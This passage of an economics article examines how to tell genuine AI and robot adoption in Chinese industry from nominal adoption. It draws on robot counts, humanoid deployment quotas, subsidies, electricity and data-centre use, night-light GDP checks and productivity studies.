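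Layoffs raise robot density even when a plant buys no robots. A plant with 1,000 workers and 20 robots has a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers. If orders fall and it dismisses 200 workers, its density rises to 250, even though some of the robots may have stopped. Density can also understate AI use. A chemical plant can rely heavily on AI to control its reactors but have hardly any robots, because liquids move through pipes.

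### How much of the equipment uses AI

Müller defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm that moves in at least three axes and follows a set of instructions for its motions. Most industrial robots have followed fixed programs. A welding arm that repeats the same path on every car door meets the definition, and so does an arm that uses a learned model to find loose parts in a bin and decide where to grip them. IFR classifies installations by country, robot type, industry and application, none of which distinguishes between these two arms.

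China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025. That is an upper limit on how many of its new industrial robots run AI, and the true number could be far lower. But factories can also add AI to robots they already have, which installation figures don't count. If factories fitted cameras and learned models to 2% of the robots China had in 2024, about 40,000 more would run AI.

Machine vision often involves no robot. China Daily's *AI boosts China's smart manufacturing pivot* (2026) describes a new TCL air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou that uses AI to inspect products. Infrared sensors detect refrigerant leaks, and special lighting helps the system find tiny visible defects. An inspection station like this could be genuine AI integration, but it wouldn't count as an industrial robot unless it had an arm. The account comes from the plant's manager, so a forecaster would still want records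 of the units the system rejected.

IFR classes warehouse vehicles as service robots and reports them separately from industrial robots. Its *Press Releases* (2026) puts worldwide sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. These figures don't show how the vehicles navigate. Müller describes "autonomous mobile robot" as a marketing term that covers a wide range of products, so the name is weak evidence that a vehicle uses learned control. Adding the industrial and service totals would count some machines twice, because when a vehicle carries a robot arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot.

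Robot density covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out driverless mining trucks. For mines, the share of material that driverless trucks carry is a better measure than the number of trucks. If half of a mine's trucks are driverless but each moves only 70% as much as a truck with a driver, they carry 41% of the material. Their share of the material could instead exceed 50% if they moved more than the other trucks by working through shift changes.

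### From 100 machines sold to 24 in effective use

An invented example shows how far a sales figure can be from AI at work. A supplier sells 100 machines that it advertises as AI-powered:

| Stage | Machines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 100 | Invoices |
| Installed | 70 | Acceptance reports from customers' sites |
| Installed and running a learned model | 40 | Software settings and records of the model's decisions |
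| In effective use, at 60% of planned hours | 24 | Running hours from the machines' controllers |

Forty machines at 60% utilisation are equivalent to 24 working full-time, although all 40 work some of the time. Readers also need to know the planned hours, because at 60% utilisation a machine planned to run 20 hours a day runs for 12, while one planned to run eight hours runs for less than five.

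The missing 76 machines affect a forecast in different ways. The 30 that customers haven't installed may be useless, or they may be waiting for an engineer. Knowing how long they have been in storage would help, because a robot stored for two years is unlikely to be part of a normal backlog. Another 30 are installed but run fixed programs. They may increase output as much as the others do, so a forecaster should count them in an estimate of automation but not in one of AI adoption. The last 16 are lost to idle hours, which could mean that the AI performs badly or that the factory has few orders.

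New plants often take time to reach capacity, so underused equipment in them is not a sign of deception. TCL, for example, designed the first phase of its Guangzhou plant to make 8 million air conditioners a year and expects to make about 4 million in 2026.

Sales growth is as unreliable as sales levels if the share of sold machines in effective use changes. If the supplier sells 200 machines the next year and customers still install only 70, with the same software and hours, sales have doubled but effective use is still 24. Even the 24 may include nominal adoption, because a robot can run for every planned hour while a worker beside it redoes the job.

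### Humanoid robots as a live test

Forecasters can follow these stages as they happen with humanoid robots. In June 2026, MIIT and the agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies launched a drive to put humanoids and related robots to work by the end of the year. The goal in their notice is the "capability" to deploy robots on the scale of ten thousand units. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reported a stronger goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use.

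The difference between being able to make robots and delivering them could decide whether China meets the aim. The robot maker UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to the newspaper Economic Information Daily. An official could argue that this factory alone provides the capability, even if few of its robots had reached customers.

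The drive also covers four-legged robots. Each province and central state company fills in a form with the number of robots it aims to have deployed by November. The form has boxes for humanoid, four-legged and other types, on legs or wheels. A total taken from these forms could therefore include robot dogs that patrol substations.

The notice sets quotas for scenarios, meaning particular jobs at particular sites. Ten provinces and cities must each choose at least 20 scenarios, and the central state companies must each choose at least ten. The template's example has ten robots in one scenario. At that rate, the provinces and cities would need 2,000 robots to meet their minimum, and 80 state companies could account for the other 8,000 even if no private factory decided it needed a robot. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* calls the drive a "state-led scale-up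 mechanism" because of these quotas and the requirement to replicate solutions that work.

Robot shipments are already large, but sources disagree on the 2025 figure. Economic Information Daily reported that Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 robots that year, while Xinhua reported 14,400, or 84.7% of the world market. That share implies a world total of almost exactly 17,000, so the higher figure is probably the world total mislabelled as the Chinese one. In the first half of 2026, one Chinese maker, AgiBot, shipped more than 8,600 robots, about ten times as many as a year earlier.

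The meaning of those 8,600 depends on who bought them, and Economic Information Daily gives no breakdown. The same robot would be very different evidence in the hands of different buyers:

| Buyer | What a sale shows | What would show productive use |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | A manufacturer is willing to try the robot | Months of output records and a further order |
| Research lab | Researchers want to study it | Nothing, since the lab makes no goods |
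| Rental firm | The firm expects to find customers | Paid hours at factories rather than at events |
| State-run training centre | Officials want data from robots practising tasks | Factories later using the skills |
| Company related to the maker | Possibly only a transfer within a group | Use by an outside customer |

Rental can also inflate a count of deployments. If a firm sends the same 50 robots to four sites in a year, adding up the sites' reports gives 200. This could become a common problem because the notice encourages leasing. But the notice also encourages payment by results, which leaves better records.

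After AgiBot's G2 robots worked on a production line at a tablet factory in Nanchang during an eight-hour live broadcast, an AgiBot executive said that G2 deployment would grow to 100 units in the third quarter. That is about 1% of the company's shipments in the first half. AgiBot may have placed other models in factories, and it may have deployed more G2s than planned, but the 8,600 clearly can't serve as a count of robots on production lines.

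Some robots seem to be making progress on real tasks. JAKA Robotics told Xinhua that its system, which it was showing on a wheeled humanoid, had cut the time to handle a bin at a headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28. The company compared the system with its own earlier performance, so the result doesn't show whether it is faster or cheaper than a worker.

In the template's example of demanding factory work, a humanoid has to plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. A robot that just met both requirements would make 240 attempts an hour and fail two or three times. Someone would have to deal with each failure, but the firm might accept this because the job exposes workers to dangerous sparks.

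Officials and analysts acknowledge that the robots aren't ready for general use. An MIIT official told Economic Information Daily that the industry still fell short in algorithms, hardware, adaptation to particular jobs and data from real machines. Analysts at Haitong International thought the main limit on sales had shifted from mechanical performance to the robots' ability to understand their surroundings, make decisions and cope with new situations. IFR similarly said in January that humanoids had yet to prove their reliability and efficiency, in a list of trends carried by RoboticsTomorrow as *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026).

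The supply side has some features of a bubble. China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025, and they had announced more than 330 models. Shipments of 14,400 come to only about 100 per maker. Many makers will probably fail or merge if factories don't start buying in large numbers. Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, expects the government's drive to raise orders quickly. That would help makers survive but make orders a poorer measure of factories' own demand. A wave of failures wouldn't prove that humanoids are useless, as the electric-vehicle industry showed after its subsidy scandal.

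### Subsidies and idle machines

According to Xinhua, regions and companies with outstanding results in the humanoid drive will get preference in policies, standards and projects, and provinces and central state companies will support the work with special funds and awards. A factory may therefore take robots to win official favour as well as for their labour.

The terms of a subsidy affect how well a sale indicates real adoption. Shanghai's Minhang district adopted rules for its robotics industry in February 2026 that support firms that buy new robot products. Like the city's token vouchers, the subsidy excludes purchases from affiliated companies. The buyer must also have developed the product further and applied it successfully, which should exclude robots that are bought but never used. How strict this condition is depends on whether "successfully" means a demonstration for an inspector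 or a year of production.

Subsidizing the use of robots would be safer than subsidizing their purchase. A city could give a factory 90,000 yuan when it buys a robot, or 30 yuan for each of the robot's first 3,000 working hours. The maximum cost is the same, but under the hourly scheme the factory gets nothing for an unused robot. A factory could still cheat by running the robot without making anything, since the electricity might cost less than the subsidy. Paying for each good part the robot handles would prevent this but require more paperwork.

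To find out whether subsidised machines in China were used, a researcher would need their running hours as well as the list of grants. Comparing subsidised factories with all others could mislead, because officials may favour well-run firms that would have used their robots anyway. It would be better to compare factories just above and just below a cut-off for the grant. If those just above it bought twice as many robots as those just below but ran them for the same total hours, the extra robots added no working time. They might still have replaced worn-out machines, which the researcher could check from the age of the older robots.

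### Checks that are hard to fake

Suppliers' records of parts sold to a robot maker can be used to check its reported production. A maker that reports building 8,000 humanoids, each with 28 joint motors, would have needed 224,000 motors. If it has bought only 140,000 and makes none itself, it can have built no more than 5,000 robots. When the parts are imported, customs records can supply the number bought. These records will become less useful if Chinese makers switch to domestic parts, which Wei Kai expects the government's drive to encourage. Imports could then fall while production rose, so the forecaster would also need domestic suppliers' sales figures.

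Parts can show only that the robots exist. The maker's accounts give some evidence of whether customers want them, because customers who are unhappy with a machine often delay payment. If annual revenue is 1 billion yuan and receivables, the money customers owe, rise from 200 million to 900 million, the maker has collected only 300 million yuan from customers that year. Slow payment doesn't prove that the robots are idle, since state companies may have long credit terms. Slow payment is more worrying when the largest debtors are the maker's own affiliates or rental firms with few customers.

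Sales of spare parts track actual use more closely than sales of robots do. Suppose a gripper pad lasts 1,000 working hours and 500 robots with one gripper each are in service. Sales of 1,500 pads a year imply about 3,000 hours per robot, which is more than a full shift every day. Sales of 100 pads imply only 200 hours. Customers may buy pads elsewhere or use up a stock that came with the robot, so the trend over several years is more reliable than one year's figure. Paid service visits also indicate use, though a spike in repairs could also mean that the robots are unreliable.

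Second-hand sales can reveal buyers who never needed the machine. If many two-year-old robots were for sale with only 50 operating hours recorded on their controllers, that would be strong evidence of buying for show. Low resale prices alone would be weaker evidence, because a robot also loses value when a better model appears.

Like contract renewals, repeat orders are good evidence that a robot works if the customer pays most of the cost itself. Under the humanoid drive's notice, however, the factory, robot maker and parts suppliers for each scenario form a consortium with an agreement on how to divide the benefits. A repeat order within the consortium may reflect that agreement more than the robot's performance. An order from a competing factory that is outside the consortium and receives no grant would be stronger evidence.

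Records may improve. IFR has added a definition of humanoids to its questionnaire for suppliers, which should make future sales figures easier to compare. The Chinese drive also includes plans for stronger "identity card" records for each robot. If these linked a robot's serial number to its owner, site and working hours, an auditor could follow the robot through sale, rental and resale without counting it three times.

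## Electricity use

A factory's electricity use can help show whether a robot linked to it by serial number is running. Power companies meter electricity to bill for it, so the figures exist whether or not a government has set an AI target. Economists already use electricity data to check other statistics, and *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) gives two examples. Until 2005, the US Federal Reserve based its monthly index of industrial production partly on the electricity that utilities delivered to industrial customers. The International Monetary Fund used electricity consumption to estimate that Jamaica's official growth rate in the 1990s, 0.3% a year, was 2.7 percentage points too low because it missed informal businesses.

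### Night lights and reported growth

Many poor countries have no good electricity data, so Henderson and colleagues used light at night to measure economic growth instead. US Air Force weather satellites pass over every inhabited place each evening and record its brightness on a scale from 0 to 63. From 1992 to 2008, South Korea's GDP grew by 119% and its average brightness by 72%, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7%.

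Their model treats both GDP and light as imperfect measures of true growth, y:

official growth = y + error in the accounts

growth in light = β × y + error in the light

They assume that the two errors are unrelated. They also compare each country with itself over time and remove changes that affect all countries in the same year, such as a new satellite or more efficient lamps. They find that when light grows by 10%, official GDP grows by about 3%. The true link is closer to one for one (β is just over 1), but much of the variation in light is unrelated to income, so predicted GDP growth should be smaller than the growth in light.

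A better estimate of growth combines the two measures. The best weight on the official figure is:

λ = (φ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here φ is the share of the variation in official growth that is real, and ρ is the correlation between official growth and growth in light. If ρ² is 0.3 and φ is 0.65, the weight on the official figure is one half. If a country reports 6% growth and the growth predicted from its lights is 3%, the estimate is then 4.5%. If φ is 0.9 instead, the weight on the official figure rises to 86% and the estimate to 5.6%. Henderson and colleagues recommend roughly equal weights for countries with poor statistics.

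Electricity consumption predicts GDP about as well as light does in the 128 countries that have data on both. Light is a much better guide to long-run growth than to growth in a single year. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's GDP fell by 13%, but its brightness fell by only 6%.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used lights to look for deliberate exaggeration. In simplified form, the regression is:

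reported growth = (a + b × D) × growth in light

D measures how authoritarian a country is. If light tracked output equally well everywhere and all governments reported honestly, b would be zero. Martinez found that b is positive, so the same growth in light goes with higher reported growth in autocracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, which covers 184 countries, autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, so one that grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

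The main objection is that b could reflect something other than exaggeration. A country's mix of industries affects the result, for example, because making steel produces more visible light than writing software. Martinez (2017), an early draft, found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification did not explain the gap, but other differences could. The stronger evidence for exaggeration is that the gap widens in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. A country's mix of industries is unlikely to follow that pattern.

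Democracies may also be a poor baseline. Chan and co-authors, who also used night lights, found that democratic governments overstate growth too, and that their popularity then rises. If so, the 35% measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do. It is also an average, so it can't be used to correct any one country's figures.

Night-time light can be used to check reported GDP because it rises with output in a fairly stable way and comes from the places where people live and work. Officials who exaggerate GDP also have no reason to switch on more streetlights. A similar check on AI adoption would need a stable link between electricity use and the work AI does.

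### What data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that use by AI-focused centres rose by 50% and projects that the total for all centres will reach 950 TWh by 2030.

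The share that went to AI-focused centres in 2025 follows from an IEA presentation. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, projects that their electricity use will triple by 2030, while use by conventional centres will rise by 40%. If A is what AI-focused centres used in 2025, then:

3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives about 169 TWh, or 35% of the total. "Triple" is a round number, so if the true multiple is between 2.8 and 3.2, the share is between 31% and 40%. The share used by AI itself could be higher or lower, because conventional centres also run some AI and AI-focused centres may do other work.

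Some of this electricity goes to training new models, which is not adoption. The IEA thinks the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference", meaning the use of finished models, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by currentclimatedp, who reviewed the agency's previous report. Without a percentage, a forecaster can't subtract the electricity used for training. The rest powers AI use for homework and film clips as well as factory schedules.

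The Chinese totals depend heavily on what they include. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, cited a National Energy Administration figure of 170 TWh for computing centres in 2025, or 1.6% of national electricity use. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) gave 49.4 TWh for "internet data services" in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. Doubling that gives about 100 TWh a year, far below 170. The narrower category probably leaves out centres that banks, telecoms companies and others run for themselves.

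Forecasts differ even more. The Chinese agency expects computing to use 800 TWh by 2030, and China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports a similar forecast of 774 TWh from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) implies only about 280 TWh for China. The Chinese agency's figure is 84% of what the IEA now expects for the whole world, so the two agencies must differ in their definitions, their expectations or both.

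### Why electricity doesn't track AI's work

AI's electricity use equals the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. A company that does ten times as many of the same tasks as a year ago may therefore use the same amount of electricity.

New uses, by contrast, can raise the electricity used per task. A simple chatbot query takes about 0.34 watt-hours, according to currentclimatedp, so a million queries use 340 kWh. The IEA finds that video generation, reasoning and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. If a million tasks each took 500 times as much, they would use 170,000 kWh, though the number of tasks would be the same and the number of firms using AI might be too.

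Henderson and colleagues could adjust for better lamps because lamps improved everywhere at about the same time. That wouldn't work for AI, since two firms in the same month can differ a thousandfold in the energy they use per task. In China, electricity use has tracked AI use only loosely. Daily token use rose about a hundredfold during 2025, but electricity use at the country's eight main computing hubs grew by an average of only about 40% a year over the past three years.

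Location is another problem, because AI uses electricity where the servers are. According to the *People's Daily*, electricity use at the Inner Mongolia hub grew by 66.5% a year over the same three years, twice as fast as at the hub around Beijing. Inner Mongolia has abundant energy, and its servers can work for customers in any province. If a Guangdong factory sends its production data to a model there, the electricity appears in Inner Mongolia's figures and the benefit in Guangdong's. A regression of provincial AI adoption on data-centre electricity would make Guangdong appear to exaggerate even if its factories reported accurately.

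Work that needs an immediate response has to stay near its users, and China Daily reports that eastern cities will continue to handle it. This work could include some factory control, but it also includes high-frequency financial trading, so the cities' electricity use wouldn't separate industry from finance either.

### AI on a factory's meter

Much industrial AI runs on small computers inside the plant, and these use very little power. Suppose a plant with an average load of 10 megawatts (MW) installs 1,000 inspection cameras, each with a 50-watt computer:

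1,000 × 50 watts = 50 kilowatts (kW), or 0.5% of 10 MW

Nobody could detect the extra 50 kW from the installation on the site's main meter, because a hot week or a large order would change the load by more. If the plant's daily average load normally varies with a standard deviation of 300 kW, a researcher would need about 290 days of readings before the installation and another 290 after it to distinguish the increase from chance. The plant would almost certainly change something else in that time.

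AI's effect on the rest of the plant may be easier to detect. The IEA estimates that AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. If AI control reduced this plant's electricity use by 3%, it would save 300 kW, six times what the cameras use. AI adoption could therefore lower a factory's electricity use, and a forecaster who looked for an increase would draw the wrong conclusion.

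Meters on individual machines, or readings every 15 minutes, can reveal more than a monthly bill:

| Pattern | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A new machine never uses more than standby power | The firm isn't using it | It is a spare, or orders are low |
| Machines run at night while lighting and ventilation stay low | A "lights-out" shift with few or no staff | Robots with fixed programs can do this too |
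| Heavy loads move to hours when electricity is cheap | Software schedules the work | A planner responded to new prices |
| The plant uses less energy per tonne of output | AI controls the process better | Output rose, or the plant replaced old equipment |

Electricity records are better for disproving a claim of AI use than for proving one. Suppose a firm reports that an AI-guided robot works two shifts a day. If the robot's meter shows only standby power for three months, the claim is false. Two shifts of activity on the meter would show that the robot is working, but only its software records can show whether it uses AI.

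Energy per unit of output needs the most care because it falls when a plant gets busier. Suppose the 10 MW plant uses 2 million kWh a month however much it makes, plus 500 kWh for each tonne. At 10,000 tonnes a month it uses 700 kWh per tonne. At 12,000 tonnes it uses 667, an improvement of 5% with no new technology. When demand is weak the figure rises, so a factory could adopt AI that saves energy and still use more electricity per tonne than before. Chinese industry used 73.0% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, one percentage point less than a year earlier (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026*, 2026).

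A researcher can allow for this by comparing months with similar output, preferably alongside a similar plant that has no AI. Turning the AI control off in randomly chosen weeks would be better still. If the plant used 3% more electricity per tonne in those weeks, the AI would be integrated into its operations. A firm that bought its system for show has little reason to agree to this test.

### China's idle data centres

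Data centres are the clearest example in AI of capacity built in response to policy. China's MIIT set national computing targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. More than 150 of them were operating when the summary appeared.

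Reports soon suggested that much of this capacity was idle, although they measured different things:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State Information Centre, 2024 | Under 5% in use | Ordinary processors in privately held servers |
| EMARKETER | Up to 80% unused | Newly built AI computing capacity |
| TechRadar, 2025 | 20% to 30% in use | Many data centres, including those backed by local governments |

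The lowest figure, from The Star's *Tech war* (2024), is the least relevant because AI runs mainly on specialised chips rather than ordinary processors. The other two figures roughly agree. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* also described a government plan to sell the surplus through a national system, which suggests that the centres were not full. For comparison, Chinese manufacturers used 73.5% of their capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

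Many of the centres were in remote areas with cheap power, too far from users for AI services that need quick responses. Demand had also moved from training models, which can happen almost anywhere, to running them. If 80% of the new capacity was idle, a forecaster who assumed it was all in use could have overestimated AI use fivefold.

Electricity readings would have exposed some of this unused capacity, but not all. Suppose idle servers use 30% of their full power. A centre that is 20% busy would then use 44% of its full power (30% + 20% of the remaining 70%), so it would look more than twice as busy as it was. Empty racks are easier to detect because they use no electricity.

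By mid-2026, large AI companies were complaining of the opposite problem, a shortage of computing capacity. The head of Tencent's cloud business told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough capacity and that the shortage was limiting growth in token use. Tencent's investment rose by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. It then invested 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 79.2 billion in the whole of 2025.

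In May 2026, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* still described many centres as idle despite the shortage, and blamed competition between local governments. The rating agency Dagong Credit wrote in June that temporary shortages and long-term idleness coexisted. A company that needs thousands of the latest chips in one place can't make do with older ones scattered across several provinces. The 44% rise in electricity use for data services shows that China's computing is growing quickly, but a national total can't show whether the growth came from the idle centres or from new ones.

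Some of the surplus may later be useful. Sixth Tone, an online magazine, compares the centres to "dark fiber", cable that sits unused until someone needs it, and reports that one in Zhengzhou was giving free computing vouchers to local technology firms. The vouchers could help those firms start using AI, but they would also make the centre look busier without showing that anyone would pay for its services.

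### Who can read the meters

The IEA finds that open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Chinese grid companies have detailed figures and can compile them quickly. In late May 2026, Huanqiu reported that Shenzhen's data centres had used 273 million kWh from 1 to 27 May, 20% more than a year earlier. It also reported an 18% rise in electricity use at Guangdong's 307 data centres in the first four months of the year. Similar totals for factories that report using AI and for those that don't would be useful, and a grid company could produce them without naming any firm.

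Grid operators can monitor data centres' meters and substations but not the computing inside, according to a State Grid researcher quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Tang's *4 trends to better understand China's data centers and their electricity demand* (2026) describes a Greenpeace study of 25 Chinese technology companies, which found that they usually disclosed their total energy use without a separate figure for data centres. The IEA uses satellites to track the construction of large AI data centres, but a finished building can still be idle.

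Electricity figures could also become targets, as power usage effectiveness (PUE) already has. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and a lower value is better. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that China's plans for data centres include measures to improve PUE. A centre can lower its PUE by wasting electricity. For example, a centre whose computers use 5 MW and whose cooling and other systems use 3 MW has a PUE of 1.6. If it runs pointless programs that raise those figures to 7.5 MW and 3.5 MW, its PUE falls to 1.47.

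Officials could also start to judge success in AI by electricity use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China's new five-year plan explicitly links computing power with the electricity system, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build. A local government with an idle centre might then want its servers to look busy. Running an extra 5 MW of servers all year would use 43.8 million kWh and cost 17.5 million yuan at 0.4 yuan per kWh. That cost would discourage most centres unless a subsidy covered it or they ran the servers when power was almost free. Yicai Global reports that afternoon electricity prices in Shandong and Sichuan have already fallen below zero at times.

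Faking of this kind would make the errors in reported AI use and electricity use rise together, whereas the night-lights method assumes that the errors in its two measures are unrelated. A forecaster could still look for faking in the timing of electricity use, as with MedTech's queries, because computing done for show might run at a constant level or surge just before an inspection.

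## Productivity and output

Productivity, meaning how much firms produce from the labour, equipment and materials they use, is the result that matters for forecasting growth. Running pointless programs in a data centre uses more electricity but doesn't help any factory make more goods. Evidence on productivity is the slowest to appear, because a firm can install AI in a month and still need years to get more output from it.

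### From one firm's gain to a sector's growth

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Economists usually measure output as value added, which is the value of a firm's products minus the materials and services it bought to make them. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together. Its growth is roughly:

TFP growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

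Here a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Suppose a plant buys robots that increase its capital by 20%, and its output rises by 10% while its staff work the same hours. Labour productivity rises by 10%, but TFP rises by only about 3%, because most of the gain comes from having more machines. A subsidised equipment boom could therefore raise labour productivity even if the AI in the new machines did nothing.

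Real gains from AI can also be hard to see in data for a whole sector. If firms that produce 20% of a sector's output become 10% more productive and the rest don't change, the whole sector gains only 2% (0.2 × 10%). Spread over five years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year. Independent checks found that China's official growth rate was too high by 0.6 to 1.8 points a year, and errors that large could hide an AI effect of this size.

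Flat national productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI has failed where firms use it. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said in April 2026 that AI's economic impact was much less visible in aggregate statistics than its capabilities were in use (Mackay, 2026, *The Measurement Gap*). The same arithmetic can also show that a claim is implausible. If officials credited AI with a 5% rise in productivity in a sector where it affected a fifth of output, productivity in that fifth would have had to rise by 25%.

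### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may fall when firms start to use a new technology. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises above its starting level. Before technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, can raise productivity, firms have to redesign processes, retrain staff and organise data. Standard accounts record much of this work as a cost rather than an investment.

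Suppose a factory has 100 workers and produces value added of 50 million yuan a year, or 500,000 yuan per worker. It moves five workers off the line for a year to clean data and train their colleagues. The other 95 produce 47.5 million yuan, so measured labour productivity falls by 5%. But if the usable data and trained staff are worth 2.5 million yuan, the factory's true output hasn't changed.

The next year, the five return to the line and the AI helps the factory produce output worth 54 million yuan, 8% more than at the start. The figures now overstate the factory's productivity growth, because part of the gain is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms build up such assets and too high when they later benefit from them.

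Preparing a factory's data for AI can be a large job. At a washing-machine parts factory in Qingdao, a team of 80 spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings to train an AI programming system, according to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026). The factory's manager said the system had shortened development of new orders by about a week and saved more than 3 million yuan a year, partly through fewer defects. If the team worked full-time and each member cost 150,000 yuan a year, preparing the data alone cost 12 million yuan, or about four years of savings. The cost may have been lower if the team worked part-time or also prepared data for other factories.

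Some of the dip can be a real loss of output. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a production line with an AI system that learns by trying different settings. The old settings were reasonably good, so many of the system's early experiments reduce output. A plant may also run its old line as a backup or keep more half-finished goods in case the new system fails. A forecaster should treat lost output differently from unrecorded investment, because lost output may leave the firm with nothing useful.

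### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on whether factories follow this pattern. Their main source is the Census Bureau's 2021 plant survey, which covered AI use in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, as well as specific technologies such as machine vision. They combined the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. A second dataset tracks about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth data up to 2021.

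Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users can mislead. Before any adjustments, plants with more AI appeared to produce more value. When McElheran and colleagues controlled for size, industry and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also controlled for management practices and the value of the plants' equipment, the difference became negative. A forecaster relying on the simple comparison would have attributed the advantages of large plants to AI.

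They then used three methods to estimate the early loss. Each estimate is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, a typical difference between plants or firms.

| Method | Comparison | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical controls | Similar plants with more and less AI in 2021 | 1.33% of TFP |
| Change within firms | The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Instrumental variable | Plants where the manager did or didn't see a lack of AI skills as a barrier | About 44% of TFP |

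The first method can't account for differences the survey missed. Plants with more AI in 2021 had been no more productive in 2019 and, on some measures, less so. This makes it unlikely that success led plants to adopt AI, but part of the 1.33% gap may have existed before they adopted it. The second method removes the effect of anything about a firm that stays the same, such as its location, but not the effect of changes that happened at the same time as adoption. It also assumes that almost no firm used AI in 2012.

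The 44% comes from a less familiar method. Plants whose managers did not report a lack of AI expertise used about 8% more AI. McElheran and colleagues used this difference to estimate AI's effect on plants that adopted it for that reason rather than because they expected unusually large gains. The method works only if managers' answers are unrelated to productivity except through AI. This condition could fail if overconfident managers see no shortage of skills and also run their plants badly.

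McElheran and colleagues tested this on two groups in which the manager's answer did not predict AI use: workshops that make custom orders, and firms with a single plant. It did not predict productivity there either, which supports the method but can't prove it. Even if the 44% loss is accurate, it applies only to the roughly 3% of plants that were on the borderline of adopting. These plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so their AI probably had poor data. Applying their loss to every adopter would be a serious mistake, and the estimates of 1% to 2% are a safer guide to the typical plant.

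Other results suggest that the plants were changing how they worked. AI use led to more unfinished goods between production stages, more industrial robots and fewer workers. A firm that had only relabelled its old software would have had no reason to make these changes.

The recovery appears in the later data. Firms that used more AI in 2017 had grown faster by 2021 in sales, employment and labour productivity. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. McElheran and colleagues don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

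These results cover only firms that survived to 2021, which could make the recovery look better than it was. If 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, ten close and the other 90 each grow by 5%, the survivors' average growth is 5%, but the group's total output falls by 5.5%. Leaving out the closed firms matters only if firms with AI were more likely to close than similar firms without it.

The losses were concentrated in older plants. This seems to be partly because AI disrupted methods that had worked well. At older plants that adopted AI, ordinary workers became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of such practices explains roughly half of the fall in TFP at these plants. Younger firms had fewer established routines to lose, and firms expanding into new markets also had smaller early losses. Plants that make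 a few products in a continuous flow did better than others, probably because their production is easier to predict.

If this pattern holds in China, a new factory such as TCL's air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou should have a smaller dip than an old steelworks. A forecast based on the average age of all factories could then be too pessimistic about the places where AI is spreading fastest.

The benefits of AI can also appear at a different plant from the costs. In a variant of the instrumental-variable estimate, plants that didn't use AI but belonged to firms that did had about 40% higher labour productivity. The size of this effect deserves as much caution as the 44% loss. But if even a small part of it is real, comparing a firm's AI-using plants with its other plants would make AI look worse than it is.

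The survey took place before chatbots became common. It is still relevant to industry because it covers machine vision, robots and forecasting, and these older kinds of AI probably make up most of what Chinese manufacturers report. Newer tools may be quicker to install, which could shorten the dip, but factories would still have to retrain staff and reorganise work.

### Separating an early dip from nominal adoption

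A forecaster can learn very little from a year without higher productivity. That result is expected if a factory bought AI to please an official and never used it, but it may also occur while a factory is still integrating AI.

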